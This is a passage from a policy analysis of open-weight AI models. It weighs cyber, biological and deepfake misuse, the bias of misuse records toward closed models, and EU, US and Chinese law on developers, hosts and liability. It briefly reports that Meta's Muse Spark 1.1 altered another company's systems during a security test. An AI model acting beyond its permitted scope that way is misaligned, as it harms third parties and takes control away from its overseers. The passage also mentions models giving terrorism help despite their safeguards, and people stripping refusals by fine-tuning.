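The nine months are an assumption, and the calculation leaves out several things. Criminals who get around a closed model's safeguards do not have to wait for an open one. Hospitals may start late because they do not know the new model can find their flaws. But criminals need time to prepare an attack, and other defences may stop it. Some owners never install repairs, so they stay exposed indefinitely. AISI warns that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

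### Does biology favour attackers?

In his reply to the industry letter, Amodei named biology as the field where attackers might have the greatest advantage. He worries that capable models could help people use widely available materials to quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccine development. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, so the argument needs support from other sources.

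The Covid-19 pandemic supports his point about defence. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, and producing and delivering enough doses for the world took far longer. A better AI model could do little about that delay, because design was already fast and vaccines can't be distributed to millions of people the way a software update can.

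The evidence about attackers is more divided. In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, found in *Public Safety* that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than sources on the internet. Models have since improved, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they now exceed its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60 per cent and can increasingly support laboratory work in real time. They also outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and solving problems that arise in the lab. Eiras and colleagues counted the need for this kind of practical know-how as an obstacle for attackers.

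People who know the steps may still be unable to carry them out. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models from mid-2025 did not help more beginners finish the central laboratory tasks. Neither the National Academies nor RAND found that AI could automate the whole process of making a biological weapon.

These independent sources support Amodei's claim that a defence would be slow. They show that models have much of the relevant knowledge, but they do not establish that a model could make an attack quick or easy. Amodei presents that possibility as a worry to be tested, and it should not count as a finding. The balance could shift if governments prepare before an attack, so that checks on synthetic DNA orders, better ventilation and stocks of protective masks are already in place when a new virus appears.

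Even if the danger is smaller than Amodei fears, open weights offer defenders less in biology than in computer security. Fairly few organisations develop vaccines or monitor outbreaks, and a provider can verify them in advance, whereas almost every business has computers to protect. Restricting a model that is dangerous in biology would therefore hinder defenders less, provided that laboratories in poorer countries could also get approval.

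### Fake voices and images

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from synthetic media (AI-generated pictures, sound and video) depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who clones a customer's voice to fool a bank is exploiting a weak procedure. The bank can fix this by calling the customer back on a known number, which works against every voice generator, open or closed. Bank staff can test the new procedure with cloned voices, but they do not need the strongest model to do so.

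Fake sexual images are harder to defend against because the harm begins when someone shares them. Victims can't prevent it by fixing a flaw, and removing an image from one site leaves any copies elsewhere in place. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image generators had added considerably to this harm by early 2024.

Open weights help researchers who build detectors, because the researchers can generate as many examples as they need. But someone who makes fakes can fine-tune the generator or leave out its watermark, and keep changing an image until a public detector accepts it. Attackers therefore probably gain more from open generators when the target is a person's reputation. For fraud, which side gains more depends more on how quickly companies change their procedures. This judgement is based on how the attacks work, and measurements of both sides' success could overturn it.

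### Why the records contain mostly closed models

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence and security institute. Its examples come from three companies that run closed models:

- In May 2026, Google described criminals preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown flaw. Google had high confidence that they had developed the attack with AI.
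- In June, Anthropic documented growing use of models to write malware and steal credentials and data.
- In July, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams and to impersonate the police.

RUSI's summary gives no count, and the sources of the examples suggest caution, because a host can detect misuse that would go unseen on a private copy. Anthropic, for instance, discovered people using Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to requests passing through the company's own system.

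When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had records of thousands of actions but could not tell whether the attacker was using a closed or an open model. It learned which four days later, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and the two companies compared their evidence. If a criminal had run an open-weight model privately, no developer would have had such files, and the model might still be unknown.

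This difference can badly distort the totals. Suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. Providers trace 40 of the closed-model attacks, while investigators identify the model in only 5 of the open-model attacks. Closed models then account for 40 of the 45 documented attacks, or 89 per cent, although criminals used both kinds equally. Even if criminals had used open models in 300 attacks, and investigators had identified the model at the same rate, closed models would still account for 73 per cent of documented attacks.

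The true numbers might still resemble the documented ones, because many criminals may prefer closed models, which are more capable and don't require a powerful computer. Providers also report attempts they stopped, so not every recorded case is a successful crime. RUSI's finding is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe, but it does show that developers of closed models have not prevented serious misuse.

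Evidence about the misuse of open models comes largely from tests. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) bases its warning partly on how DeepSeek's R1 performed in an evaluation by MITRE, an American research organisation. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of AI models' answers gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, despite the models' safeguards. These tests measure what a model will provide, but not how many terrorists have asked for such help.

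### Data that could settle the question

Researchers could learn more from records of real events in computer security than in any other field. For each flaw an AI model finds, they need to know when someone reported it, when a fix became available, when half and then 90% of owners had installed the fix, and when attackers first used the flaw. Z.ai's public record of the flaws its models found would be a good place to start. Researchers could count the vulnerable systems that were still online when the company published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, and repeat the count every month.

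If owners had repaired most systems before the first attacks, the early search for flaws would have helped defenders more. Attackers would have gained more from the weights if attacks rose soon after the release and mostly hit unrepaired systems. Researchers would also have to record how defenders found each flaw, because success with a closed model would be evidence for giving defenders early access, not for open release.

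To correct the bias in the misuse records, the police could examine a random sample of the computers they seize in fraud and hacking cases. They would record which models were stored on each computer, whether somebody had removed the models' refusals, and whether the suspect had used the models in the crime. They should also look for accounts with hosted services, so that they count the use of both stored and hosted models in the same cases. This would miss criminals who are never caught and those who rent computers elsewhere, but it would not depend on a developer noticing the misuse.

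For biological weapons, waiting for a record of attacks would be too dangerous. Health agencies could instead run exercises with a harmless stand-in for a new virus, giving a strong model to some teams and not others. They could then measure how long each team takes to detect the stand-in, develop a test and prepare a treatment. If the model saved only a few days in a response that takes a year, giving it to every laboratory would do little to offset the help it might give an attacker.

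## What the law asks of developers, hosts and users

Governments have to make rules for open models before anyone has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. Those rules can apply to developers before they release a model, sites that host its weights, companies that rent out computers to run it, and people who use it to do harm.

| Point | What a rule can require | What it misses |
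|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer tests the model, documents it or withholds it | Developers in other countries, and dangers that the tests do not reveal |
| Hosting sites | The site checks, restricts or removes a model | Copies that people have saved or share privately |
| Computing providers | The provider identifies its customers and refuses some of them | Models that run at home, and providers abroad |
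| Harmful use | Courts punish the person who did the harm | Offenders whom the police cannot find |

Only a rule that applies before release can stop a dangerous model from spreading. Mistakes in such a rule also do the most harm, because a mistaken ban takes the model away from everybody. Punishing harmful use leaves honest users alone, but it happens after the victim has been harmed. Checks by computing providers could work fairly well for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few people can run at home, but not for one that runs on a laptop.

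Hosts already have some legal duties, but these concern illegal material rather than models' dangerous abilities. The EU's Digital Services Act has required hosting sites of every size to provide a way to report illegal content since February 2024. Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement does not cover the models that produce the images.

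### The EU's exemption and where it ends

The main binding rules on open models are in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every such developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. Developers must normally also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU, but open-source developers are exempt from both requirements.

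To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. The developer does not have to publish the training data or describe it as fully as the Open Source Initiative requires. The European Commission is stricter about licences, and its July 2025 guidelines exclude any model for which some commercial users need a separate licence. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably fails this test because Moonshot requires large sellers to enter into an agreement with it.

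The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that its abilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation is

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With about 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro would exceed the limit after training on roughly 16 trillion tokens. The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens each, which took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations per model, less than a four-hundredth of the limit. Most small research models are therefore far below it.

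A developer whose model crosses the threshold can try to show that it is not a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. This flexibility matters because distillation can give a smaller model dangerous skills with little compute.

The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights makes protection against theft pointless, but the other duties remain. An open-weight developer must do most of this work before release, for example by filtering the training data.

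The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to the older Llama and Qwen models and the original R1.

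The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the Act does not require its approval before release. The fines give developers a reason to be careful, but once open weights have been released, withdrawing or recalling them no longer works. Özcan and colleagues had complained in July 2025 that existing governance was not equipped for the risks of open-weight models.

### From monitoring to a voluntary review in the United States

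In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended collecting and evaluating evidence of the risks, then restricting models later if the evidence justified that. This advice to the Biden administration never bound developers, and it concerned models much weaker than today's.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary review of AI models. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order is in force, but it explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for publishing a model.

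The order does not mention open weights. Officials exempted them in the detailed framework, which they finished by 1 August and discussed with companies on 4 August. News organisations described the exemption differently.

- Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that it covered open models made by American companies.
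- Bloomberg's account, in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, emphasised Chinese models.
- The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* made no distinction by country and gave Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples.
- AFP, in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, cited Axios for the claim that the review applied only to closed models.

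These accounts are compatible. Ramkumar adds that only closed American models with leading hacking abilities would go to the government, which leaves out Chinese open models as well. The review therefore most likely excludes all open-weight models. Outsiders could not confirm this from the framework, which the White House had still not published on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had also left most smaller and open-source developers out of the previews. Those developers are exempt for now, but they cannot see the terms or judge how long the exemption will last.

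The exemption for open-weight models is hard to defend on safety grounds. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If both versions were good enough at hacking to qualify for review, the government could examine version 1.1, which Meta can switch off, but not version 1.2, which Meta could not switch off once the weights were public. AFP suggests the real reason for the exemption was to keep the United States competitive with China.

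A second voluntary arrangement may partly fill the gap by letting outside auditors look at open models that the government's own review leaves out. Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, signed it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

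### Danger and Chinese competition in Congress

Politicians often discuss the worry that a model could help people do serious harm together with the worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models. A simple way to separate the two worries is to ask whether a rule would still apply if an American company published the same weights.

None of the six bills below had become law by early December 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers the first, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers the second, and *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) covers the fourth. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) covers the other three.

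| Bill | Latest step | What it would do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill | Unveiled July 2026 | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Dangerous ability |
| Senate draft | Reported September 2026 | Create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Dangerous ability |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised outline, 19 November 2026 | Set minimum federal safeguards and generally keep state laws that protect at least as much | Dangerous ability |
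| Bill on American open models | Advancing in September 2026 | Promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Chinese competition |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Passed a House committee, January 2026 | Give Congress 30 days to block certain chip exports | Chinese access to chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Chinese access to chips |

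The bills about dangerous ability would affect open and closed models differently. A government can shut down a hosted model at any time, but it has to stop an open one before release or rely on orders to hosts and cloud companies. A "kill switch" is therefore close to useless once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, while a power to block releases could work for both kinds of model.

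The House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek off civilian agencies' systems. The risk of hidden backdoors is a sensible reason to keep an untrusted model out of a power station, but these bans don't stop criminals from downloading the same models or American ones.

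*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. Whether this works depends on what evaluators do when a model fails, since a schedule puts pressure on them to approve it.

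The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, is asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2 December 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Safety rules for frontier models have support in both parties, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain with a Republican president, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act may already have lost some of that support. Its Republican co-author had not endorsed the revised version, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

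### What export controls can still reach

American export controls generally do not cover technology that its owner has already published. The Biden administration kept this principle in its rule of 13 January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of certain powerful closed models. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the rule left out published weights. A developer could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

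The government has much more power over a hosted model than over copies that companies already hold. On 12 June 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off worldwide because it could not verify every user's nationality. That restriction has since ended. The department could not have used a letter to switch off the copies of Kimi that American companies already had.

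Export controls can limit the computing power available for a developer's next model, but they have no effect on models it has already published. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments of chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Kasanmascheff reports that an operator may also need a licence to serve such a customer with chips it already has. This could slow Chinese developers and give defenders more time before the next strong open release.

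It is hard to predict how much this will slow them. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, and that a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's most advanced chips illegally. The US Commerce Department has also approved some sales to China. According to Lau and colleagues, it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped by then.

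The government could also put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to them. It had not done so over distillation by mid-October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). An article in Just Security argues against export controls on open models themselves. It says they would require developers to check every customer's identity, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse within the United States.

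### Support and hesitation in China

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China regard open-weight distribution as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. The committees are political opponents of that strategy, but Xi's speech supports at least the claim that the state wants openness.

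China's binding rules concern services more than model weights. Its interim measures, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download does not offer such a service, although many Chinese developers do both.

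This freedom may narrow, though so far there are only signs of it. Xi also warned about the advance of AI in the same speech, and The Wire China suggests that limits on open weights may now be necessary. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But Z.ai itself chose to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

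MacCarthy thinks the American exemption wastes an opportunity. If every model had to pass the same safety tests before entering the American market, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to take part, and the Chinese government would have a reason to negotiate common rules.

### Should developers answer for misuse?

Eiras and colleagues want the law to punish people who misuse a model and to spare its developer, unless the developer built it to encourage misuse. The June executive order follows the first part of this advice by directing prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing hacking and fraud laws. Developers' liability is less settled. According to Baker Botts, a White House task force first met in late October 2026 to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

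MacCarthy disagrees with Eiras and colleagues. He argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level before releasing a model, whether or not they publish its weights, and that governments should ban models that don't meet this standard. Critics reply that testing a model is pointless if anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation, but this answer is weak because the developer of a closed model keeps some control over both. A better answer is that testers can remove the safeguards before they test the model, as Seger and colleagues recommend.

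He is more convincing about enforcement. People usually get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run large models on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies, though he concedes that foreign providers are harder to reach. A ban would make a model of more than a terabyte much harder for most people to use, but it would not stop a well-funded group with its own copy and its own machines. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also recommends that policymakers pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models.

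The two positions come closer if the law distinguishes a developer's own carelessness from a stranger's crime. American courts sometimes assess carelessness with a simple comparison. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a thorough test costs 2 million dollars and has a one-in-five chance of preventing a release that would do 21 million dollars of damage. The expected saving is 4.2 million, so the developer should pay for the test. If the chance is one in twenty, the saving is about 1 million and the developer can reasonably skip it. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain.

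The Senate draft would create this kind of duty of care, which largely answers the objection that developers cannot foresee what strangers will do. Someone who adapts a small model to Basque has no reason to expect a cyberattack, but Z.ai did, because it had reported that GLM-5.3 could plan complete attacks. A victim who sues must still prove which model the attacker used and that its release made a difference, and investigators often cannot identify the model. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a weak incentive by itself. A duty to test before release is the better rule for the few models that might do great harm, because it does not depend on tracing anyone.

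The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects. This protects volunteers and gives the company a reason to check the software it uses. The directive does not settle who pays when a criminal misuses a model that works as designed.

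Some American proposals would go further and make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. That would punish a host for a model's origin, even if the model were harmless. A site with hundreds of thousands of models also could not test them all. A narrower law would require hosts to remove a model once a court or regulator has found it dangerous. Hosts could automatically block exact copies by their digital fingerprints, but somebody would still have to look for altered versions.
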